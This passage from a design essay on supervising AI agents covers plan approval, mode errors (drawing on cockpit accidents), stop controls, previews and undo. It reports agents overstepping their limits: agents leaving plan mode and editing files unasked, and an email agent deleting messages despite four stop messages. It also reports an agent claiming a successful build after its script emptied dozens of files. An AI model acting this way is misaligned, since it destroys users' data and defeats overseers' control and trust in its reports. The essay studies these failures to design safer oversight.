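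*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for finding such choices, including assumptions an agent makes to fill gaps in its instructions without telling the user. Listing the steps more clearly only partly solves the problem, even after the work is done. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a diagram of an agent's completed steps with an ordinary chat record. The diagram helped people recall the steps, but it helped more clearly with finding errors in the structure of the work than with finding errors inside a step, such as treating a fictional place in a CV as a real European location.

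Suppose 31 of the emails in the customer-accounts job bounce. The agent might resend them to each company's billing contact, someone the account's owner may never have meant to inform. The approved plan doesn't cover this decision, and sending an email is irreversible.

An agent should therefore return to the overseer when something the plan relied on turns out to be false. Magentic-UI does this when its orchestrator judges that the plan has failed. This works best when failure is obvious. On a set of web puzzles that reveal a password when solved, it replanned in 52.9% of tasks, about as often as it failed. Most office work has no such clear signal of success. If the plan relies on the wrong meaning of "inactive", every step will still succeed and the orchestrator will not replan.

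Ordinary software, not the agent, should therefore check the important assumptions. The approved plan could include limits such as "no account on the list has paid in the past three months" and "no more than 1,250 accounts". A program would check these limits just before the archiving and again before the emails, and stop the job if either failed. A single paying customer on the list would stop the job, but a few more accounts passing the twelve-month mark overnight would not.

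When the agent comes back, the display should show what has changed since the overseer last approved the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver must already track the plan, the agent's goals, its current state and its earlier actions, and that current interfaces don't support this. Showing a complete new plan adds to this load, because the overseer has to find the changes from memory. Three of Magentic-UI's twelve users asked for plan changes to be more visible. For the bounced emails, the display could read: "New step: send 31 notices to billing contacts. Reason: the owners' addresses failed. Nothing else has changed." The comparison should always be with the last approved version, because small revisions can otherwise add up to a plan that nobody approved.

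The same display would help when the overseer makes the change. If an edit to one step makes the later ones incoherent, Cocoa replaces them automatically, which happened 14 times in the lab study. This saves work, but the person who changed one step may now have several others they have never read. The interface should mark those steps and keep the old ones available, as some of Cocoa's users wanted. If nothing else has changed, it shouldn't require another approval. Three of Magentic-UI's users found it excessive to have to approve a change they had requested.

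People also change their minds about the goal. Cocoa's users often worked out what they wanted to explore only after seeing the results of earlier steps, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct answer shifted while the agent worked. An agent can't plan for these changes, even if it understood the original request well. For open-ended work, Feng and colleagues recommend making short, partial plans and deciding the next steps after the first results are in.

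For a more predictable job, a designer can have the agent do the reversible steps first and pause before the irreversible ones. The agent archives the accounts, then shows the employee the result before sending the emails. The employee may see the names and decide that people who have been customers for ten years should get a phone call instead. The company can still restore every account, and no customer has been emailed.

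## Showing what the agent may do now, and stopping it

Having an agent pause before it emails customers protects them only if the agent does pause and the employee knows what will make it resume. An agent that is only allowed to plan can look the same on screen as one that is allowed to act freely. These permissions are modes, and designers of text editors and cockpits have learned a good deal about how people lose track of modes, some of it from accidents.

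### Why people miss the mode they are in

Tesler defined a mode in 1981 as a state of the interface that lasts for a while, is not tied to any one object and serves only to determine how the system interprets what the user does. Caps lock fits this definition because it types nothing itself but changes what the next key types. In *The Humane Interface*, Raskin called an interface modal with respect to a gesture, such as a keypress, when the response depends on the current state and that state is not the user's locus of attention. By this definition, caps lock is a mode only for someone who isn't thinking about it, such as a user who has forgotten it is on.

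By this definition, a label reading "Agent mode" in the corner of a window doesn't remove the mode for an employee absorbed in wording an email. Raskin's alternative was the quasimode, a mode that lasts only while the person keeps doing something, such as holding down the Shift key, so they don't have to remember which mode the system is in.

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, tested this idea on 24 people using a simplified version of vi, an editor in which the same letter keys either type text or move the cursor. A second computer interrupted them every few seconds with another task. Participants changed modes either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while typing, and in half the conditions the whole screen turned dark pink during typing. Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal accounted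 for 11% to 16% of the variation in errors and the colour for only 4% to 5%. The pedal also helped people get back to work faster after an interruption, but the colour did not.

In a second experiment, 15 experienced users also tried a pedal that they pressed once to start typing and again to stop. By the stricter of two ways of counting errors, this pedal was no better than the keyboard, so the benefit had come from holding the pedal down to stay in typing mode rather than from using a foot.

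Many agent products show the mode with a coloured label or border. This is worth having, but in these experiments even changing the colour of the entire screen was the less effective remedy.

### When the automation changes mode by itself

A text editor changes mode only when someone presses a key, but an autopilot can also change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the early 1990s, argued that this gives a supervisor a new task, which they called mode awareness. The pilot has to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

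In one study, twenty airline pilots flew a simulated mission. During an aborted takeoff, 13 of the 20 did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation completely correctly, and one of those said he had just been following standard procedure. Later in the flight, the radio signal that guides the final descent failed, and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. An agent's interface should therefore never signal a change of mode only by removing something from the screen.

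Sarter and Woods also describe how a pilot can change mode without meaning to. Before the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Normally this would only have set a new target, but because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, it also switched the autopilot to a descent with the engines idling. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

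Two years later, another A320 crashed after what was probably a simpler mode error. On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148 was approaching Strasbourg at night with 96 people on board. The crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. To set this, a pilot pressed a button in the middle of a panel to choose between an angle and a vertical speed, then turned a knob further to the right to set the number and pulled it to begin the descent. Both modes used the same knob and small window.

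| | Angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the window showed | −3.3 | −33 |
| What it meant | 3.3 degrees downward | 3,300 feet per minute downward |
| Resulting descent | About 800 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |

*The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, an analysis by RVS, a computing research group in Bielefeld, gives the normal descent rate as 800 feet per minute. Flight 148 descended about four times as fast and hit a mountain about a minute into the descent, killing 87 people.

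The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) explains how the controls made this mistake easy. The digits in the window were three times the size of the letters that identified the mode, and a pilot could read those letters only from directly in front. Turning and pulling the knob was one continuous movement, so a pilot in a hurry could easily skip the separate step of choosing the mode.

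The aircraft's main display drew a box around the name of a new mode for ten seconds. However, a pilot had to be looking within about two degrees of the name to read it, and one concentrating on the navigation screen could miss it altogether. The main display did not show the chosen number. The captain extended the airbrakes twenty-eight seconds before impact, so he had evidently just read the speed from the main display. The descent rate on the same display should already have turned amber, but he did not react.

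The investigators considered a mix-up between the modes highly probable but could not prove it. *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists other causes. The two pilots were flying together for the first time and communicated badly, and the airline had not fitted equipment that warns of approaching ground. The crash therefore doesn't show how much harm a confusing window does by itself.

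The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* nevertheless called for changes to the displays, because something could disrupt a crew's cross-checking again "whatever the level of training may be". The Commission wanted the target value on the main display and an unambiguous number in the window. Later A320s show a vertical speed as −3300, so a pilot who sets a vertical speed by mistake sees the error in the number, where he or she is already looking.

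A button that reads "Approve" in every mode has the same flaw as the old window, because the employee has to remember which mode is on. In the customer-accounts job, one button could read "Save this wording" and the other "Send 1,200 emails", so the employee can see what each click will do.

### Agents that left plan mode

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent may read files and propose steps but may not change anything. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which describes a plan mode for spreadsheets, gives the usual sequence: the agent asks questions, presents a plan and, once the user agrees, leaves plan mode and carries out the plan. If a language model judges whether the user has agreed, it can misread a sentence as agreement and end plan mode by mistake.

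Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported several failures of this kind on the company's forum. *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* describes a failure in a version built in November 2025. The user left his desk while a plan was unfinished and returned to find that the agent had carried it out, creating about 50 files. He also reported deleted files and lost data. The agent had acted on a message telling it to implement the plan, but the user said he never wrote that message. Most of the technical detail comes from an analysis he asked the agent to produce, so its explanation of the cause is only a guess. A company representative replied that the team knew about plans running without confirmation and was working on the problem, and suggested saving work often and using a separate copy of the code.

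In March 2026, Pineiro reported in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode* that the agent had built a feature while he was still planning it. The company called this a known issue and advised users to start a new chat when entering plan mode, because the restriction was "more reliable at the start of a new session". It later said an update had fixed the issue.

*I can't believe this bug is back again*, a report on a version built in April 2026, describes an agent that asked what the work should cover and took the user's answer as permission to start. The agent requested a switch to agent mode, in which it could edit files. The software reported that the switch "was rejected by the user", but the next system message read, "You are now in Agent mode." The user noticed in time, and no files changed. According to the report, the agent also had conflicting instructions to make no edits in plan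 mode and to be proactive about switching to the best mode.

The company described the contradictory messages as a race condition, in which two operations ran at nearly the same time and the result depended on which finished last. It was tracking several similar reports but could not say when a fix would arrive. In the meantime, users could turn off automatic mode switching and add "stay in plan mode" when they answered the agent's questions.

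These complaints come from individual users, so they don't show how often plan mode fails. The replies confirm that the problem was real, but they left users to keep repeating a restriction that the screen showed as active. An indicator that is sometimes wrong may be worse than none, because the overseer has less reason to check.

### Limits that software enforces

The company's advice to start a new chat suggests that the restriction was an instruction to the model, which can weaken as a conversation grows longer, because a block in the software would not. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, distinguishes more generally between interruptions enforced by the software that runs the agent and prompts that tell the model to ask for help. It argues that an agent should make clear which applies and should not rely solely on the model's interpretation.

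*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a redesign of an agent's plan mode. In the earlier version, the agent entered and left plan mode by itself, and it sometimes failed to leave, so a person had to free it from a read-only state. In the new version, the main agent hands the planning to a second agent that has only tools for reading and so cannot edit a file even if it misunderstands the user. The main agent then shows the plan to the user, who approves it or asks for a revision.

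This arrangement works well as long as the reading tools only read. A tool that runs any command the model writes can also delete files, even if it is labelled as a reading tool. The main agent also keeps all its tools while the user considers the plan, so the design offers less protection during the wait for approval than during planning. To protect both stages, a program outside the model has to check every tool call against the current mode before running it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal, includes such a check. The model chooses an action, and a separate component compares it with the owner's policy and prevents it from running if the policy doesn't allow it.

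An instruction in the conversation is a poor way to prevent a deletion, but it is still useful for limits that no program can recognise, such as "don't sound pushy".

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent working on her email. The agent, OpenClaw, was open-source software that ran on a Mac mini in her home and exchanged messages with her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. Yue had told the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This workflow had gone well for some time on a small test inbox.

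Her real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a long session can fill that space. The software then compresses the earlier conversation so that the agent can continue, a step called compaction. Yue said that compaction lost her instruction to wait. The agent began running commands to clear the inbox, including one labelled a "nuclear option" to bin every email older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

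At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", and she stopped the agent only by ending all the processes on the machine. In a screenshot quoted by International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent afterwards wrote that it had violated her instruction and would not do so again, but such an assurance offers no more protection than the instruction did.

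Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, reports that hundreds were deleted. Yue described watching the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, which suggests that it did delete some emails.

Yue, who works on AI alignment, gave a clear instruction, noticed the problem while it was happening, and told the agent four times to stop, if her first question counts. Better attention or clearer wording would hardly have helped her. She believed the agent was in a mode where it had to ask first, but that mode existed only as a sentence in the conversation and ended when the sentence disappeared. Nothing on her phone could have shown her the change, because no part of the software had a record of it.

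She tried to stop the agent by sending messages in the same conversation. A chat message can fail to stop an agent because the software holds it until the current run ends, or because the model receives it and continues anyway. A user on a phone may not be able to tell which happened.

### Deciding what each mode permits

A designer can avoid most of these failures by writing down what each mode permits and having a program enforce it. For the customer-accounts job, four modes are enough:

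| Mode | Look up accounts | Write drafts | Archive accounts | Send emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ask first | Yes | Yes | After the employee agrees | After the employee agrees |
| Act freely | Yes | Yes | Yes, if on the approved list | Yes, to owners on the approved list |
| Stopped | No | No | No | No |

The employee should be able to open this table from the mode's name. Standing rules can forbid additional actions in every mode. Sarter and Woods recommended reducing the number and complexity of modes, so a designer who wants to add a fifth mode should first try to remove one of these four.

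The program should store the current mode in one place outside the conversation, where compaction can't erase it, and read it before each tool call. Keeping a single record would also make contradictions like the one in Cursor less likely. If the program can't tell which mode applies, it should use the more restrictive one.

No agent should be able to increase its own authority. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* lets changes that reduce an agent's authority take effect immediately but requires the agent to ask before its authority expands. The rules differ because an unnecessary reduction causes a delay, whereas an unnecessary increase can lead to the loss of a database. The agent can therefore switch from acting freely to asking first whenever something looks odd, but the screen has to show the switch. Otherwise the employee may spend the afternoon waiting,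 unaware that the agent needs an answer.

An increase in what the agent may do should require a human act that a program can verify, such as pressing a button that the agent cannot press. The user who reported the rejected switch proposed blocking every switch unless the latest message explicitly asked for one. That would help, but something would still have to interpret the message, and in the November report the message did not come from the user. A button avoids both problems. The program should also record who pressed it, when and on which device, so that people can find out how the agent got into its current mode.

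The quasimode is harder to apply to agents. An employee is unlikely to hold down a key for an hour while an agent works, but could reasonably hold a button while the first twenty emails go out. For longer jobs, the employee could grant a permission that expires, such as letting the agent act freely on a list of accounts for thirty minutes before it returns to asking first. As with the foot pedal, forgetting about an expiring permission leads back to the safer state. But it lacks the pedal's constant physical reminder, and Sellen and colleagues did not test anything like it, so a designer shouldn't expect the same reduction in errors.

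### A stop control outside the conversation

Even with good modes, an agent will sometimes do permitted things that turn out to be wrong, and the overseer needs a way to halt it. The number of actions that get through in the meantime is easy to calculate:

**actions completed = actions per second × seconds until the agent stops**

If the agent sends five emails a second, it reaches all 1,200 recipients in four minutes. If the employee takes 12 seconds to notice a problem, decide to act and press the button, 60 emails have gone out. One in thirty recipients is a paying customer, so on average two paying customers have received the wrong message. If stopping takes three minutes, roughly the time Yue spent sending messages, 900 emails have gone out, about 30 of them to paying customers.

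Slowing the agent down is therefore often more effective than improving the stop button. If the agent sends one email a second, an employee who takes 12 seconds to react will stop it after 12 emails. The whole job then takes twenty minutes, which is fine because nobody is waiting for the notices. The agent could also send twenty emails and then pause until the employee has looked at them. No stop control is fast enough to prevent the nine-second database deletion.

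The calculation starts when the error becomes visible. If the error is silent, the employee may never press the button, so a stop control can't replace the checks on the plan.

The stop button should work without the model's cooperation. Once it is pressed, the program that runs the agent's tool calls should refuse all further calls, whatever the model writes next. The agent can still answer questions in this state, which helps the overseer find out what happened. The button should be on every device from which the overseer can give the agent work, and in the same place in every mode, so that pressing it can become a habit. Tesler noted that users of modal software often ask how to get out of a mode, and overseers should not have to work out how to stop an agent during an emergency.

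"Stop" is also ambiguous. It might end the current step, the whole job or every agent on the machine, and it may or may not stop helper agents and queued emails. Yue had to end everything on the machine because she had no more precise control. In the customer-accounts job, one button could read "Stop this job and its two helpers" and another "Stop all agents". Someone in a hurry should not have to choose between five kinds of stop, so the larger button should stop more than necessary.

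After the employee presses the stop button, the screen should report what actually stopped: "Stopped at 10:42. 340 emails sent, 835 cancelled. 25 had already reached the mail service and may still go out." These figures should come from the mail system, because an agent that has just gone wrong is an unreliable source. The display should read "Stopping", not "Stopped", until the program has confirmation of the stop.

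Restarting the agent increases its authority, so a person must do it as a separate step, and the agent should restart in plan-only mode. The employee can then correct the list and undo whatever the company can still undo before the agent sends any more emails.

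## Showing actions through the things they change, and making them reversible

The employee has to see what the agent's actions do to the accounts before correcting a list or undoing a change. Agents act by issuing commands, and many interfaces just show the overseer those commands. Direct manipulation starts from the things the person cares about, and its theory explains what a command alone leaves out.

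### Why a command is hard to judge

Shneiderman worked out the style by studying programs that people loved using, including full-page text editors, the early spreadsheet Visicalc and video games. He proposed four principles:

- The screen always shows the object of interest.
- People move things, select them or press labelled buttons instead of typing complex syntax.
- Operations are quick, small and reversible, and their effect is visible immediately.
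- Beginners can do useful work with a few commands and learn the rest gradually.

In VisiCalc, changing one cost immediately updated every total that depended on it, so users saw the consequences without asking for them. An agent types its own commands, so its overseer gains little from an interface that removes the need to type them. Visible objects and reversible operations matter more to an overseer than to someone operating the software directly, because people are more likely to want to undo an operation they didn't choose.

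Hutchins and colleagues describe two kinds of distance between a person and an interface. Semantic distance is the gap between what the person has in mind and what an expression in the interface means. Articulatory distance is the gap between that meaning and the expression's physical form, such as a word, a colour or a position on the screen.

The employee wants to know whether a customer still uses the service. The condition "paid last week" is semantically much closer to that question than a condition such as "last login before 5 December 2025". Moving customers who paid last week to the top of the list also shortens the articulatory distance, because a row's position shows the employee that it needs attention.

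Practice can hide these distances without reducing them. Hutchins and colleagues quote an expert user of the text editor vi who only had to think "delete that word" for his fingers to type the right letters. He had memorised the translation, so he no longer noticed it. An overseer who has read a hundred archiving commands may feel that the next one is obvious. But a command's effects depend on the data it runs on, so the next one may do something different from the ones the overseer remembers.

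### One action shown three ways

Suppose the company repeats the customer-accounts job for a smaller product called Notes. This time the agent finds 412 accounts, and three of them paid last week. The interface could show the archiving as a command:

`archive-accounts --product notes --last-login-before 2025-12-05`

It could also show a sentence: "Archive the 412 Notes accounts that nobody has logged into for twelve months." Or it could show the accounts themselves, with the most recent payments first:

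| Account | Last login | Last payment | Automatic connections this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour Dental | 14 months ago | 4 days ago | 2,310 |
| Ortega Freight | 19 months ago | 5 days ago | 871 |
| Lund Printing | 13 months ago | 6 days ago | 64 |
| Pine Street Choir | 26 months ago | 25 months ago | 0 |
| 408 more | | | |

The command is exact, and someone who knows the database well might notice that it checks only logins. But it doesn't show the number of accounts or their names, so the employee would have to work out the search results mentally to find the three paying customers.

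The sentence gives the number and uses the employee's own terms, but it hides the same three customers and can be wrong about the command. If the agent forgot to limit the command to Notes, the sentence it wrote could still mention only Notes. An ordinary program should therefore write the sentence from the search results.

The list reveals the paying customers, but only because of its order. If it were alphabetical and the employee read twenty rows at random, the chance of seeing even one of the three would be

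**1 − (392 × 391 × 390) ÷ (412 × 411 × 410) ≈ 14%**

Sorting the list by payment date puts the three accounts at the top, but this works only if the designer guessed that payments would matter. A safer method is to give each assumption behind the job its own column and list the accounts that contradict the most assumptions first. A person scanning the names may also notice something that has no column, such as that several of the accounts belong to hospitals.

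Even a well-sorted list can't show accounts that were wrongly left off it, or effects outside the customer database, such as a billing system that cancels a subscription whenever someone archives an account. For these, the employee needs to see the rule as well as its results. The list should therefore come first, with the sentence as its heading and the command one click away for anyone who can read it.

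### Previews and their limits

A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens, and its form depends on what will change. For an edited file or record, a before-and-after comparison marks what the agent would remove and add. For a command that affects many items, a dry run lists the items that would change without changing them. A preview of an email should show the recipients, text and attachments, and a preview of a payment should show the payee, the amount and the account it comes from.

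Some early evidence favours showing people the things a program acts on over showing them its steps. Shneiderman cites studies in which programmers with a detailed flowchart understood and corrected a program no better than those with the code alone. Programmers given a description of the program's data did consistently better than those given a description of its control flow. But these studies are more than forty years old and involved people studying programs rather than supervising agents, so the case for previews still depends mostly on theory.

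Most agent work also lacks a single visible object like the document in a text editor. The Notes job affects a customer database, a mail service and perhaps a billing system, and the designer has to decide which of them to show. Hutchins and colleagues add that direct manipulation has trouble distinguishing one item from a whole class of items, and that a script is usually better for repetitive work. If the company wants to archive inactive accounts every night, today's list can't show the employee which accounts the agent will archive next month. The employee has to approve a rule, with today's list as an example of what it does.

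Previews can also be wrong. A customer may log in between the preview at 9:00 and the archiving at 9:30. If the agent searches again at 9:30, it may archive accounts that were never on the employee's screen. The program should save the approved list, work only from that list, and skip any account that has changed since. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar safeguard, a service that rejects out-of-date proposals at the moment they would take effect. A dry run can also report the direct changes correctly but miss those that other systems make in response.

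A preview can also be too long. Shneiderman warned that pictures take up space and that experienced users would rather have a table of 50 document names than ten icons with shortened names. A preview of thousands of changes should begin with totals and exceptions, such as "3 paid last week", and let the employee open any group.

De Masi (2026) argues in *Terminal Is All You Need* that graphical interfaces suit agents badly, and observes that coding agents have converged on text, even inside graphical editors. Language models read and write text, so a command needs no translation, whereas an agent using a graphical screen has to interpret an image and work out where to click. De Masi cites one comparison in which agents did up to 20% better when they acted by writing Python code than by filling in structured requests. The paper's figures on how badly agents handle graphical screens date from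 2024 and are out of date, but text can still be the simpler medium even for an agent that has become good at clicking.

De Masi also argues that text suits the overseer because the agent's actions, explanations and requests for approval all appear in one readable stream. This is true for a programmer reading a short comparison of two versions of a file, but much less so for a customer support employee reading a database command. De Masi draws mainly on software development and proposes an experiment in which the same people oversee a task once through a text stream and once through a replay of a graphical screen, to compare how accurately they intervene.

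But the agent and the overseer don't have to use the same medium. The agent can issue commands while an ordinary program shows the employee which accounts those commands would change.

### Reviewing related changes together

Reviewing 412 accounts one at a time would take hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all of its changes as one comparison, so that the overseer can judge related actions together. Nobody seems to have tested whether overseers catch more errors this way, but grouping the changes does make some errors easier to see. For example, a customer who paid last week may not look unusual until the overseer sees them listed with 409 customers who haven't paid for a year.

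Approving changes as a group can also let a bad change through among hundreds of good ones. Changes should therefore share a group only if the agent makes them for the same reason and the company could undo them in the same way. In the Notes job, the 409 accounts with no sign of use form one group. The employee should be asked about the three paying customers separately. The emails belong in a separate group even though they go to the same customers, because only the archiving is reversible. The employee should be able to remove any item from a group without rejecting the rest.

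Groups of actions shouldn't grow too large either. If an agent writes a report from a list and then a budget from the report, all in one group, an error in the list spoils the report and the budget before anyone sees it. A good place to end a group is just before the agent builds on the group's results or does something irreversible.

### Undo instead of a confirmation

When an interface uses a confirmation, people have to judge an action before they have seen its result. Raskin thought this was usually the wrong time to judge it. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000) illustrates his argument with an accident at a board meeting. The writer had been taking the minutes on a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer, when a colleague asked for a copy. He meant to choose "Beam Memo" but chose "Delete Memo". A confirmation box appeared, but because he was thinking about beaming the memo, he thought the question was about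 that and clicked "OK", deleting an hour's worth of notes. The device could undo changes to a memo's text, but not the deletion of a memo.

Making a confirmation harder to click doesn't ensure that users reconsider the action. In a correction to *The Humane Interface*, Raskin wrote that an unpredictable confirmation gives users something new to think about, so they may forget to reconsider their original decision. His son Aza Raskin gives the example of the game Guild Wars in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart. The game made players type a character's name before deleting it, so they concentrated on the typing rather than the decision. He advises carrying out the deletion and offering to reverse it, as Gmail does.

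Undo also takes less work than confirmation when most actions are right. The employee reverses three mistakes instead of answering 412 confirmation questions, one for each account.

But this saving depends on someone noticing the mistakes. People usually notice their own slips within seconds, as the Palm Pilot's owner did. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed until a customer complains three weeks later, after other people have changed the same records. An agent's undo therefore has to remain available much longer than a text editor's and reverse one change without disturbing the later ones.

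Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, also warn about undo that sometimes fails. Undo encourages people to take risks, which is fine as long as it works. If it works 99% of the time, they learn to rely on it and make mistakes they would have avoided without it. In Microsoft Word 5.1, switching to the outline view made it impossible to undo the previous edit. Word 6 fixed this and could undo up to 100 steps, but a user who went back too far and then touched the space bar could no longer redo the undone steps. Dix and colleagues reasoned from these examples and ran no experiment, but their argument applies strongly to agents. An overseer who believes everything is reversible will give an agent more freedom, even with actions that can't be undone.

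### Which actions can be taken back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes:

- **No effect:** the action only reads something, such as a file or a web page.
- **Reversible:** an exact opposite exists, as when the agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- **Compensable:** no exact opposite exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after an email or paying a fee to cancel a ticket.
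- **Irreversible:** nothing makes up for the action at a reasonable cost, as with a settled payment or the deletion of data that has no backup.

Zhai and colleagues argue that only different tools, not a better model, can change whether an action is reversible, because even a more intelligent model can't unsend an email. In a comment on Aza Raskin's article, a reader describes one such tool, which makes deletion reversible by marking a record as deleted and removing it from the database only later.

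They also measure how reversible a job is by the share of its tools that have no effect or an exactly reversible one. The customer-accounts job has four tools: looking up accounts, writing drafts, archiving and sending emails. Only sending emails can't be exactly reversed, so the job scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. This score doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool or how much harm the tool can do, so 0.75 isn't a sign of safety when the agent will send hundreds of emails. An action's class can also depend on its content. A correction may be enough after an email with the wrong date, but not after one that revealed another customer's medical records.

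There are four main ways to take an action back or hold it back:

| Method | How it works | In the Notes job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save the state beforehand and restore it later | Restore the customer database as it was at 9:00 | Erases everyone else's changes since 9:00 |
| Inverse operation | Perform the exact opposite | Restore the archived accounts | Needs a record of what changed and the old values |
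| Compensating action | Do something further to make amends | Email a correction | The customer has already read the first email |
| Delayed sending | Hold the action for a while | Keep the emails in a queue | Works only if someone looks in time |

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods. The software confines the agent's local work to an isolated area and takes snapshots of the files and running programs there. It can't take a snapshot of a remote service, so it records how to reverse each change the agent makes through that service, for example by keeping the old values of a database row. When someone rolls the work back, the software restores the local snapshot and reverses the remote changes together. If it restored only the local files, a report the agent had written could no longer match the database it describes. In tests on system and database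 administration, this added 1% to 3% to the time a task took, so the slowdown is a weak reason to leave out undo. However, the approach works only if the remote service offers a way to reverse each change.

The system also has to record the rollback in the agent's conversation, which otherwise still describes changes that no longer exist. Guo and colleagues add a description of the restored state to it and keep the record of what failed so that the agent doesn't try it again.

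Erasing the agent's memory of its actions can be worse than leaving it out of date. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports research that found five ways restoring a snapshot can go wrong across five agent frameworks, including a double payment. An agent restored to a point before it paid a bill has no record of the payment and may pay again. In the Notes job, it could send every email twice. The list of sent emails must therefore be stored outside the snapshot, and the mail program must check it before sending.

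Delayed sending avoids the need to reverse anything. O'Reilly's *Temporary Undo* describes how Gmail shows an undo button for a few seconds before it sends an email. That is long enough for someone who has just pressed the wrong button, but not for an employee who is overseeing an agent and is in a meeting. If the employee checks on the agent every two hours and a queue holds each outgoing email for one hour, an email has a 50% chance of still being there at the next check. The hold should last at least as long as the gap between checks, or end only after the employee has opened the queue.

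Researchers have given this little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a way to roll back in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to reverse effects on the outside world. *POLAR* (2026) notes that the recovery systems it reviews don't show beforehand how they would reverse an action, so people can check the method only after using it. A preview could include this information: "Archiving: reversible until 5 March. Emails: no undo after 9:00 tomorrow." The employee would then know which part of the preview to read most carefully.

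### When undo itself fails

Users of Google Antigravity, a coding tool with built-in agents, have reported both an undo that did nothing and one that destroyed files. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 describes an agent that ran a script to edit many files at once. The script opened each file for writing before reading its contents, which emptied the file. It damaged about 54 files and removed roughly 6,000 lines. The agent had reported that the program built successfully, but that build took place before the script ran. The user then clicked "Undo changes up to this point", but nothing happened and no error message appeared. The user recovered the files from Git, a separate system that stores versions of code, but lost all work since the last saved version. Someone replying on the company's forum said they couldn't reproduce the problem and asked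 for more details.

In *Bug Report*, another thread on the forum, a user returned to an earlier point in the conversation and expected the files to go back to their earlier contents. Instead, the tool offered to delete files that the agent had changed since then, and deleted them if the user confirmed. Another user reported losing files this way twice in one day, and also recovered them from Git. A later reply said the problem should be resolved.

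These few users' accounts show that undo can itself be dangerous and needs a preview like any other dangerous action, though they don't show how often Antigravity's undo fails. The user who reported the deletions asked for a comparison showing what would change in each file. The dialog did say "Delete", but people who have just clicked "Restore" don't expect to lose files.

_Z11's report doesn't establish why undo did nothing. One possible cause is a gap that Anthropic documents in its own coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each of the user's requests, but it records only changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Rewinding doesn't undo changes the agent makes by running commands, or most edits by helper agents. Claude Code also skips certain linked files, but it displays a warning with the number skipped. Anthropic recommends using Git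 as well, which is sensible for programmers but doesn't help an employee who has never heard of it.

An undo button should cover everything the agent can change. For files, this means recording changes in the storage system, below the agent's tools, so that undo covers edits made by a script as well as those made in an editor. For outside services, the designer has to find a way to reverse or delay the actions of each tool the agent can use. If a tool's actions can't be reversed or delayed, the agent should ask a person before using it, or not have it at all.

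When an undo can't reverse everything, the button's label should make that clear. "Undo" is misleading if the emails have already been sent, whereas "Restore 409 accounts (emails already sent)" is accurate. Afterwards, the screen should show what the customer database now contains: "406 accounts restored. 3 not restored because a colleague has edited them since." The employee should also be able to reverse the undo.

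The saved copies must also be somewhere the agent can't delete them. The agent that wiped a production database deleted the backups too.

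## Showing what the agent is unsure of

An employee who can restore 409 accounts still has to work out which ones need checking. The accounts the agent was unsure about are a natural place to start, if they are the ones it is more likely to have handled wrongly and the display makes clear what each doubt is about.

### Kinds of doubt

An agent can be unsure for several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

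| Kind of doubt | In the customer-accounts job | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction is ambiguous | "Inactive" could mean no logins or no use at all | The employee's answer |
| Information is missing | The agent found no payment record for 18 accounts | A search in another system |
| Sources conflict | Billing lists a customer as paying, but the sales records list it as closed | A rule about which source counts, or a person who knows the customer |
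| The agent assumed something | It assumed that notices should go to the account's owner | The employee confirming or changing the assumption |
| The action may fail | The mail service may reject 1,200 emails at once | A trial with a small batch |

A message reading "80% confident" could describe any of these rows, so the employee can't tell from it which problem the agent has. The employee can say what "inactive" means in one sentence but can't do anything about the mail service.

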